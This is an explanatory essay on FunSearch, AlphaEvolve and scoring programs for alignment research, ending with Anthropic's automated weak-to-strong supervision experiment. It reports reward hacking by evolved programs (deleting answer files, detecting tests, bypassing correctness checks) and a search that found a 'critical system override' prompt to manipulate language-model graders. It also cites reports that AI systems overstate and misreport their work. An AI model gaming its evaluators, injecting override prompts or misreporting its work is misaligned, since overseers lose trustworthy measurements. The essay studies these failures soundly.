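# Evaluator-driven discovery systems and the automatic scoring of alignment problems

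## Alignment research, evaluators and scores: the basic concepts

Evaluator-driven discovery systems are programs that search for solutions to a problem. A language model proposes candidates, a second program scores each one, and the scores guide the next round of proposals. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, have found new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms this way. The approach works only if someone can write the scoring program. A programmer can write one for a sorting routine in an afternoon. In AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, people have written scoring programs for some problems but don't know how to write them for others.

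### What alignment researchers produce

The hard part of alignment is getting a system to do what was intended even when no one can check. A chief executive who asks a GPT-4-generation chatbot how to maximise profits can probably tell whether its advice would bankrupt the company. As TIME magazine pointed out, a more capable system may give advice too complex for any human to evaluate, and researchers fear that such systems could develop goals that would be catastrophic for people.

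Alignment researchers develop training methods, test models, try to explain how networks work internally, and prove theorems about when a training or oversight scheme would work. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one training method in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). The company wrote example conversations and practice scenarios to train a particular kind of misbehaviour out of its models. Tests put a model in an invented situation and record what it does. One practical result of trying to explain networks is the probe, a small detector that reads a network's internal activity for signs of, say, a lie.

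Two further products are less tangible. The first is concepts, such as "scheming", which *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses to mean an AI covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody could design a test for scheming until somebody had thought of the concept. The second is the judgement that a system is safe enough to release. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe this as an estimate, based on all the available experiments, tests and arguments, of the probability that the next system is not scheming. They want the estimate to be calibrated, meaning that of all the systems given a 90% chance of being safe, about nine in ten are safe.

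### What an evaluator is

An evaluator is a program that takes a candidate solution and returns a score without human judgement. Suppose a programmer wants a faster sorting routine. The evaluator runs each candidate routine on a few thousand lists of numbers, checks that every output is in ascending order and contains exactly the input numbers, and times the run. A routine that gets any list wrong receives a failure score, while a correct one receives the negative of its running time, so that faster routines score higher. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, recommends this kind of scoring, with a single number to maximise and a correctness requirement that speed cannot offset.

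Once the evaluator exists, improvement can become almost mechanical. The method, called hill-climbing, is to change the routine, score it, keep the change if the score went up, and repeat. It does not require understanding why a change helped.

A useful evaluator runs unattended, because a search may need thousands of scores. According to Google Cloud's guide, AlphaEvolve cannot search on a problem if a person has to judge each solution by hand. For cases where an expert can compare two solutions by eye but cannot write down a formula, the guide suggests having the expert pick the better solution in each of many pairs, then fitting a statistical model that learns a score s from those picks. In the standard version, the probability that the expert prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))), so a large difference in score means a near-certain preference. The learned formula can then score solutions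 without the expert, but it will also reproduce the expert's consistent errors.

The evaluator must also be fast. Google Cloud suggests about ten minutes or less per candidate. One machine can check 144 candidates a day at ten minutes each, or 86,400 at one second each. If the real measurement is slow, Google Cloud advises running a quick check on every candidate and the full measurement only on those that look promising. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* sets a stricter standard of a few seconds per check, with many checks running at once.

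A fast evaluator is useful only if its score separates better candidates from worse ones. A score of only "sorted" or "not sorted" would give a search no basis for choosing which of two working routines to build on. Running time provides that basis and lets the search improve routines gradually, but noise can hide small differences. If the same routine's running time varies by 5% from one run to the next, a single run will usually not reveal a 2% improvement, which is why Google Cloud asks for repeated timings and for a score that comes out the same each time. Many tests mark each question only right or wrong, but, as Wei notes, averaging over many questions produces a graded score.

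### Faithfulness, proxies and ground truth

The evaluator should also be faithful to the goal. Andrew Ng, quoted in Willison (2025), gives a workable criterion for this. If a skilled human judge finds one version of a system significantly better than another, its score should be significantly higher, and if the two perform about equally, their scores should be close. When the scores and the judge disagree, Ng considers the evaluator wrong. This assumes that the judge is right, which is reasonable for most software but much less so for some alignment questions.

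Sorting has ground truth, a set of correct answers against which a program can compute a score, because every list of numbers has one correct order. The speed part of the score relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property of interest. The programmer cares how fast the routine will be for its eventual users, but the evaluator measures running time on the test lists. If users' lists are mostly in order already and the test lists are thoroughly shuffled, the evaluator can rank two routines the wrong way round even when its code has no errors.

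Some problems need no proxy. One example Wei uses to illustrate AlphaEvolve is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. The size of the outer hexagon is both the score and the goal, so a better score is a better answer. Very few alignment problems are like this. A researcher who tests a training method on today's models usually wants to know whether it will work on other models, in situations nobody wrote a test for.

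### Exploitation and held-out tests

An evaluator can rank every ordinary candidate correctly and still fail on the candidates a search turns up. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, and it is much older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection. In one case, MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a tool that repairs software this way, on a sorting program with a bug. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. (This is why the evaluator described above also checks that all the numbers are still there.) In another case, GenProg met a limit on processor use with programs that slept forever. In a different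 experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the target answers, and it and all its competitors then received full marks.

The editors chose these anecdotes from about 90 submissions for being good stories, so they can't be used to estimate how often such surprises happen. But Lehman and colleagues think evolved programs probably surprise their makers most often because the score selected for something other than what the experimenter intended. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. A proxy usually tracks the real goal in the cases its designers had in mind, but hard optimisation leads to other cases.

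In the GenProg cases, the experimenters eventually closed the loopholes by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. They could do this because they were able to inspect a winning program and see that it was broken. Leike expects this to become harder as models outgrow their supervisors' understanding, and compares it to "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

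The usual protection is a held-out test that the search never uses. If a routine is faster on the lists used in the search but not on fresh lists from a real user, it has probably been fitted to the search's lists, whereas a gain on both is probably real. Google Cloud's guide tells users to recheck winning candidates on held-out data when those candidates are models or data pipelines.

A test stops being held out as soon as its results decide which candidates survive. Charles Ofria, one of the researchers in Lehman and colleagues' collection, wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from getting faster at copying. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to climb. Ofria had used the same test inputs every time, and the surviving programs had evolved to stop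 copying when they met those inputs. Varying the inputs helped only partly, because programs then evolved that ran their faster behaviour some of the time at random, and some of them passed the test. A separate test also can't catch mistakes that it shares with the score.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Writing an evaluator requires some agreement about what counts as success. Leike distinguished crisp from fuzzy tasks in 2024, and Bowkis and colleagues treat the distinction as a spectrum. Crisp tasks have clear success criteria that experts agree on, while fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. Writing the code for an alignment experiment is near the crisp end, because the code either runs the specified procedure or does not. Working out what the experiment's results imply about a future, more capable model is near the fuzzy end.

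Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph shows a bus, although few could write down the rule they use, so people can supply reliable answers for a machine to learn from. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Asking more of those physicists would not have corrected the error.

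An evaluator can also be too slow to be useful in a search, even if the criterion of success is clear. Wei mentions the claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli, which takes a few seconds to state, though finding out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years. *benchmarking real work* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose achievement is hard to check, and counts both as fuzzy. Another LessWrong post, *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, goes further and argues that "hard to verify" is not a natural category. Separating unclear goals from difficult checks matters in practice because more money or computing power can help with a check that is merely expensive, but cannot settle what the check should measure.

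### How much of alignment has a score?

Wei proposes that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and calls this the "verifier's law". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues similarly that AI can practise whatever it can check. Part of Wei's evidence is that AI has beaten most of the benchmarks anyone has proposed, nearly all of which are easy to check. But *benchmarking real work* observes that tasks that are hard to grade rarely become benchmarks, which weakens this evidence. Failures on tasks that are hard to check give the law some support. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), reports that AI systems oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks and on those that a program cannot easily check.

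If automated research advances fastest where a score exists, it matters a great deal how much of alignment has one. Researchers at the same company describe this differently. Leike lists several areas where progress is already measurable, including the conduct of released models, which one AI can probe while another rates the results. He thinks a carefully revised scoring rubric could probably make more areas measurable, but concedes that research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, may stay fuzzy. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (2026), emphasize instead that automation has concentrated on fields with crisp measures, such as mathematics and software, while many questions in AI safety have none. Their example is forecasting the risks of future systems, which has no ground truth. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has unusually many questions of this sort.

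The matter has become pressing because AI now does a good deal of the research at leading laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures drawn from internal work records. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Outsiders have only a limited view of the evidence behind such figures. The evaluation organisation METR conducted its own study that autumn, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

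Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), warns that large amounts of fast AI labour could accelerate the development of more capable systems while safety work still depended on slow and scarce humans. Safety would then fall behind unless it turned out to need little labour. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how research is currently divided between safety and capability. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that in a sample week in July about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety, as did about 12% of the power used for research that AI itself carried out. Both figures are conservative, because Anthropic classed work as capability research when it served safety and capability equally.

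## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search with an evaluator, and what they have found

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, the older of the two systems, which searches over short programs. The name is short for "searching in the function space", because the system looks for a function that builds a good answer rather than the answer itself. Language models often write plausible code that is wrong, and the evaluator filters it out. FunSearch's best-known result concerns the cap set problem.

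### The cap set problem

A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three distinct vectors sum to zero modulo 3. Three vectors sum to zero modulo 3 exactly when their entries in each coordinate are all equal or all different. The problem is to find the largest cap set in each dimension.

In dimension 2 there are nine vectors, which form a 3×3 grid. The set (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) is a cap set, because its four triples sum to (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), none of which is zero. A cap set cannot have five vectors. Three different vectors that sum to zero always form a line in the grid, which can be a row, a column or a diagonal, if diagonals may wrap around the edges. The lines run in four directions, and each direction divides the grid into three parallel lines. A cap set has at most two vectors on any line, so five vectors would have to split 2, 2, 1 in every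 direction. Each direction would then have two lines that contain a pair of vectors, which gives eight pairs in total. But five vectors make ten pairs, and every pair lies on exactly one line, so the total would have to be ten. The largest cap set therefore has 4 vectors.

Dimension 8 has 6,561 vectors and therefore 2^6561 possible sets, too many to try. But checking one proposed set is easy. For any two vectors a and b, only −(a + b) modulo 3 could complete a forbidden triple, so the evaluator goes through the pairs and looks for that third vector in the set. A set of 512 vectors has 130,816 pairs, which a computer checks almost instantly. If the set passes, its score is its exact size, so no proxy is needed.

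### FunSearch step by step

The user of FunSearch first writes a skeleton, the part of the program that never changes. For cap sets, the skeleton is a greedy procedure. It scores every vector with a function named "priority", then goes through the vectors from highest score to lowest, adding each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple. FunSearch evolves only the priority function. A poor priority function produces a small cap set but never an invalid one, because the skeleton enforces the rule.

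Suppose the first priority function gives every vector the same number, and the skeleton breaks ties in counting order. The skeleton then collects exactly the vectors that contain no 2, because any vector with a 2 completes a triple with two earlier vectors, one with all its 2s changed to 0s and the other with all its 2s changed to 1s. This gives 4 vectors in dimension 2, which is optimal, and 256 in dimension 8, far below the optimum.

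To improve on this, FunSearch picks a few of the better functions found so far, usually two, and puts them into a prompt in order of score, named as successive versions of the same function. The language model writes the next version. FunSearch runs it inside the skeleton, has the evaluator score the resulting set, and stores the function with its score. It discards functions that crash or run too long. Functions with high scores are more likely to appear in later prompts, so the model mostly writes variations of those.

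A search like this can get stuck if descendants of one early success fill every prompt. FunSearch therefore keeps several populations, called islands, that evolve separately. Periodically, it empties the weaker half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8, where the largest previously known had 496. It searches for programs, even though a computer can add and remove vectors far faster than a language model can write code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this helps because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while the far more numerous mediocre ones may not. Searching among short programs would then favour structured objects and avoid messy ones that lead nowhere.

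Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, presented the results as the first discoveries made with a language model on open problems in the mathematical sciences. Ernest Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, called the excitement unwarranted in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*. He judged FunSearch neither an especially promising technique nor an unusually large contribution to mathematics. The cap set check establishes that the set has 512 vectors and no forbidden triple, but it doesn't establish whether the result matters.

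### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to about 20 lines, using millions of samples from a small language model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) extended the method to whole files of code in any language, using stronger models and only thousands of samples. The user puts comments around the blocks of code that may change, and everything else stays fixed, including the scoring function.

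A prompt contains earlier programs with their scores, and may also contain equations or relevant papers. The model usually replies with a diff, a list of edits that each quote an existing passage and give its replacement, so it can change a few lines of a long file without rewriting the rest. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many proposals quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones.

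AlphaEvolve can run quick checks on a candidate before slower ones. This makes slow scoring practical, up to about 100 hours of computing per candidate if many machines share the work. It can also track several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that extra scores often help even when only one of them matters. They suspect that programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, so including a mix of them in a prompt gives the model more varied material.

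The AlphaEvolve paper also tests which parts of the system matter by removing components on two tasks, matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Results got worse when the model saw the same starting program every time instead of programs from the evolving database, and when the prompt left out background material. On matrix multiplication, a small model alone did worse than the mixture of models.

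For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for the desired object. Each program gets the best object found so far and a fixed time to improve it, for example 1,000 seconds. Its score is the quality of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials. The successful programs tend to specialise, with some making large gains from a poor start and others refining an object that is already nearly optimal.

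### Matrices, records and data centres

AlphaEvolve's most publicised result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. Novikov and colleagues report a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be matrices, so the method can be applied recursively. The number of multiplications for large n×n matrices then grows roughly as n^2.792 instead of n^2.807.

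Finding a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications amounts to writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of as few simple terms as possible, with one multiplication per term. AlphaEvolve evolved the program that looks for these sums. The evaluator ran each program from many random starting points and rounded the numbers it found to whole or half numbers, so that the method would be exact. The score combined the smallest number of terms reached with the fraction of starts that reached it. The score included the fraction because the number of terms rarely changes. Without it, a program that reaches 49 terms on half of its starts would tie with one that reaches 49 once in a hundred, even though the first is a better basis for further work. The search improved on the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes.

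On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the matched constructions are probably optimal. The improvements vary a lot in size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size so that all touch it, one more than the previous record. For Paul Erdős's problem on overlapping sets, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

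Google also applied AlphaEvolve to its own data centres. A machine wastes capacity when it runs out of memory but still has idle processors, or the reverse. Novikov and colleagues evolved the rule that ranks the available machines for each incoming job, and scored it in a simulator that replayed past workloads. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory, the winning rule ranks machines by −(c + m + m/c + c/m). The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c equals m, so the rule prefers machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. The rule beat the existing one on recent workloads held out from the search. After Google deployed it, measurements across its machines showed that the rule recovers 0.7% of their computing resources on average.

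A second project made an important routine for training the Gemini models 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. A third sped up a routine for running a model by 32%. In the first two projects, the engineers set up the problem so that a bad candidate could do little harm, and the evaluator could therefore mainly measure efficiency. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that can already run the job, and the evolved part of the training routine decides how to divide the calculation without changing what it calculates. In the third, AlphaEvolve edited the code of the calculation itself, so the engineers compared every candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

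Some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical records were later beaten. It had raised a lower bound in a problem about sums and differences of sets from 1.1446 to 1.1584. Georgiev and colleagues report that other mathematicians soon reached 1.1731 with methods closer to those that had produced the earlier record. Two mathematicians also raised one of its bounds on overlapping functions from 0.8962 to 0.9016, and a longer AlphaEvolve run then reached 0.961. By 2026, AI mathematics had also moved well beyond evolved constructions. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists many Erdős problems that OpenAI's general models had resolved, along with ten results from its Astra model on longstanding problems.

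### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and three colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, set out to report every problem they tried, even briefly, whereas a company announcing a new system has reason to lead with its successes. They ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some solved and some open. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. The system rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

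Most runs evolved search programs for one fixed case. In what the team calls generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that works for every problem size, and the program's score was an average over many sizes. One such run dealt with Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions that slightly improved on the known one. A second Google system, Deep Think, then proved the formula for the construction's size, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. Both cases needed a proof because an evaluator can test a construction only on particular problem sizes.

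The table gives some of the other results. Larger numbers are better in every row except difference bases, where smaller numbers are better.

| Problem | Best known result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Difference bases (small sets whose differences cover 1 to n) | 2.6571 | 2.6390, after the team supplied code for a known construction |
| Points in a 64×64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112, after hints about symmetry |
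| Volume of a sofa that fits around two corners in three dimensions | 1.7699 | at least 1.81 |
| Length of a sequence of +1s and −1s with discrepancy 2, a measure of imbalance | 1,160 | 200 without help, 380 with a hint |
| Exponent comparing a set's differences with its sums | 1.2715 | about 1.21 |

AlphaEvolve also failed to find counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, including Sidorenko's conjecture about graphs and Crouzeix's conjecture about matrices. These failures are hard to interpret because the conjectures may be true and have no counterexamples. The discrepancy result is more informative because a sequence of length 1,160 exists, and the search fell far short of that length.

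Hints made a large difference. In one finite geometry problem, AlphaEvolve at first found only constructions of a mediocre size. When the team ran it again and told it that a certain smaller size was possible, but not how to reach it, it eventually found several constructions of that size. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem used it. The published results therefore come from both the system and the people who set up the problem, and they aren't evidence of how well the system would work for a user who knows little about the subject.

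Two of the experiments had correct scores that could still mislead. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team scored programs only on grids whose side length is a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found a program that was optimal for all of those grids but did badly on many other sizes. The other experiment looked for sets of numbers modulo a large prime whose set of sums and set of products are both small. AlphaEvolve slightly beat the best known rate at primes near a billion. But the mathematicians wanted to know what happens in the limit as the primes grow, and on closer analysis the team concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would become negligible there.

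The study of 67 problems reports its failures, but its results don't give a success rate for mathematics in general, because the problems were selected. Most could be restated as finding the best value of some number, and often AlphaEvolve was suited to only one side of the question. For example, one example is enough to show that a cap set of 512 vectors exists in dimension 8, but showing that none has 2,000 requires an argument about all possible sets. The earlier collection of about 50 problems was also selected. Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to put them to the system. These studies are good evidence that evaluator-driven search works where checking is exact and takes little compute, but they don't show what fraction of alignment questions can be put in that form.

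### Loose checkers

Georgiev and colleagues also describe several searches that exploited mistakes in their evaluators. The clearest case concerned the smallest possible density of triangles in a graph with a given density of edges. Plotting this minimum against edge density gives a curve. The team asked AlphaEvolve for 100 graphs, plotted each as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and scored the result by the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on such a part passes below the curve, through combinations of densities that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and scored better than the true optimum.

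The repair used two facts about the curve, that it never falls as edge density rises and that its slope never exceeds 3. The team therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve lies below these lines, so the area under them is never smaller than the true area. Minimising that area now led the search to the correct curve.

In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator approximated an integral numerically. The search always ended with highly irregular functions for which the approximation was inaccurate, so they received impossibly high scores. Allowing only step functions with steps of a fixed width would have prevented this, and the team used that restriction in related problems.

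Evaluators that contained a language model were especially easy to exploit. In one game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify a hidden function, partly by questioning a cheap language model that had access to it. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but certain wordings led it to repeat the formula in its answers. The best programs came to be those that extracted the formula fastest. In another game, cheap models played three guards in a logic puzzle with a $110 prize. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misinterpreted the convoluted questions. After many rewordings, the search found a prompt announcing a "critical system override" that required the guard to tell the truth, and the average rose to $110.

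The team could recognise the triangle error immediately because another mathematician had already proved what the optimal curve is. Open problems have no proven answer to compare against. A loophole is obvious when it produces an impossible score, but when it produces a score slightly better than the record, it looks like a discovery. To catch such loopholes, the team used slower and stricter checks. In one problem, they compared a quick evaluator that used rounded arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. In another, on triangles that overlap as much as possible, they recomputed the areas by an independent method.

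Similar errors can go unnoticed in code. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves faster versions of routines for graphics processors. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside programmers who tried some of the routines could not reproduce the gains. The company then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The guides to AlphaEvolve recommend including such a check, but it only works if candidates cannot bypass it.

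### Making a score where none exists

Cap sets have a natural score, but many practical problems don't. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve's users four ways to get one. They can calculate it from the candidate's output, run the candidate and measure its speed or memory use, test the candidate in a simulation or with another reliable proxy, or, if the candidate produces a statistical model, test that model on unseen data. If none of these works, Google Cloud considers the problem not yet ready for AlphaEvolve, and the user's main task is to build a proxy. Google's data-centre simulator was such a proxy, and measurements on the real machines later confirmed its results. Someone who builds a proxy for an alignment property, such as the absence of a hidden objective, may have no comparable way to confirm the proxy's results.

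A score also has to distinguish between failures. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives the example of a program that plays matches in a tournament. Early candidates may all win the same number of matches, so the guide suggests adding a bonus for points scored within matches: score = matches won + w × (points scored ÷ points possible). The weight w must be less than 1 so that the bonus can't outweigh a win. Suppose one program wins two matches with 90% of the possible points, and another wins three with 50%. If w is 0.5, they score 2.45 and 3.25, and the program with more wins ranks higher. If w is 3, they score 4.7 and 4.5, and the program with fewer wins ranks higher.

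Partial credit for correctness is harder to get right. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving a program that passes four of five tests a score of 0.8, so that the score shows it is close to correct. However, the company's guide to choosing a target describes its strict correctness requirement as the main defence against reward hacking. An evaluator can satisfy both recommendations if it ranks incorrect programs by how many tests they pass but scores them all below every correct program.

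The guides also differ from the original system on using language models as graders. Novikov and colleagues let a language model grade properties that are hard to put into a formula, such as a program's simplicity, and add the grade to the scores that guide the search. Google Cloud now warns against using a model's raw grades this way because they are slow, noisy and quickly exploited. It advises turning the judgements into a fixed formula before the search begins.

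Sometimes an exact check exists but takes too long. Nagda and colleagues faced this when they used AlphaEvolve in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. They wanted stronger proofs that certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem, are hard to solve even approximately. Such proofs depend on small, intricate structures called gadgets, and a better gadget gives a stronger theorem. Checking a gadget can take time that grows exponentially with its size, so they had AlphaEvolve speed up the checking program as well. An evolved checker might contain errors that favour bad gadgets, so they used the fast version to guide the search and verified the final gadgets with the original, slow method.

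Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, goes further and constructs scores for conjectures that have no obvious score. One of his three case studies is Rota's basis conjecture. A basis of an n-dimensional space is a set of n vectors from which every other vector can be built in exactly one way. The conjecture is that if n bases are written as the rows of an n×n grid, the vectors within each row can always be reordered so that every column is also a basis. For example, the rows in the plane could be (1,0), (0,1) and (2,0), (1,1). The first column contains (1,0) and (2,0), which point in the same direction, so it is not a basis. Swapping the two vectors in the second row makes both columns bases.

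Bérczi had AlphaEvolve evolve procedures that repair a faulty grid by small exchanges, rather than asking it for a proof or a reordering of one particular grid. He scored the procedures on test grids chosen to be difficult, in up to 13 dimensions and with vectors of 0s and 1s. Complete success was rare, so a procedure also received credit for each column it made valid. The swap above raises the number of valid columns from one to two. His other two studies apply the same approach to rebuilding a graph from partial copies and to pairing up Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column.

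In all three, changing the labels or coordinates leaves the problem the same, but a program may do well only because of how the test cases are labelled. Bérczi therefore usually scored each procedure on several scrambled versions of the same case and used the worst result or something close to it. He ran about ten experiments per problem, lasting from a few hours to two days, and improved the test cases and closed loopholes between runs. In his experience, a search without a carefully graded score tends either to stall or to exploit the evaluator.

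He presents the results as explicit procedures and new conjectures, and claims no proofs. Rota's conjecture requires only that a suitable reordering exists, whereas his evaluator tests whether a repair procedure reaches one on the chosen grids. If a procedure succeeds on all of them, mathematicians have a concrete pattern to try to prove in general. Failure is little evidence against the conjecture, since a reordering may exist even if no short sequence of simple repairs reaches it.

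## A controlled experiment on weak-to-strong supervision

Weak-to-strong supervision is one version of the central problem in alignment. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and researchers measure how well the stronger model learns from a teacher that is often wrong. The weak model represents people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A program can score the results because the researchers have correct answers that the weak model lacks. In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of giving this problem to a team of AI agents.

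### Where the problem comes from

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the set-up at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers. Burns and colleagues expected this method to scale poorly to models that can write, for example, a million lines of code too complicated for anyone to check. They had no superhuman models to experiment on, so they replaced the human supervisor with a small model and the superhuman system with a larger one.

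They trained the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. Then they trained the larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision, a level they call the ceiling.

A student that learned to predict the teacher's labels exactly would also reproduce the teacher's mistakes. But a large model has already learned a great deal from its initial training text, and may need the labels only to identify which task to perform. In experiments with models from the GPT-4 family, students almost always outperformed their teachers, and larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones.

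The size of the improvement depended on the task. On standard language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between teacher and ceiling. On reward modelling, predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, they usually recovered only about a tenth. This was discouraging because companies use reward models to help align chatbots. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but no method they tried worked on every task.

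### Performance gap recovered

The share of the gap that a student closes is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 4.6/20 = 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 19.4/20 = 0.97. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would get 0. A student that did worse than its teacher would get a negative PGR.

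Because PGR is a ratio, the same gain in accuracy raises it more when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. One percentage point adds 0.05 in this example but would add 0.2 if the gap were five points, and random differences between training runs would also have four times the effect on PGR.

Computing a PGR requires correct labels, both to grade the student and to train the ceiling model. Such labels exist for mathematics problems and recorded human preferences, but not for the tasks that motivated the research, which no human can judge.

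### Nine agents and a scoring server

The Anthropic experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two of Alibaba's open Qwen models. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters, and the student, a newer model, had 4 billion. The gap between them was large, and a training run took less than two hours.

The experiment used three datasets, each requiring a choice between two labels. In the chat dataset, the model had to decide which of two answers was better. In the mathematics dataset, it had to decide whether a solution was correct, and in the coding dataset, whether a program solved a problem. Each dataset had one test from the same source as the training data and another from a different or harder source. The harder mathematics test used problems from the AIME, an American competition.

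Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat dataset, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each had its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with tools for training models and the researchers' code for the published methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded code for the others to use. Their sandboxes contained no correct labels, so an agent sent its student's predictions on the test questions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Agents could do this as often as they liked.

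Each agent also received a short, deliberately vague research direction. One example, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in *Import AI 454* (2026), was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out what a model knows without labels. Beyond that, the agents chose their own ideas, experiments and analyses.

After five more days and 800 hours of combined agent time, the best PGR was 0.97. The agents' work and the training runs cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. This dataset poses much the same task as reward modelling, which had been the hardest of the original settings. Burns and colleagues had recovered about 10% of the gap there, though with different models.

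The human comparison is limited; *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a bounded human comparison". Two people tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and started with the humans' code. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. The experiment shows that agents can raise this score far above what a week of careful tuning achieved, at low cost. It is much weaker evidence of how agents compare with researchers who have the same freedom and time.

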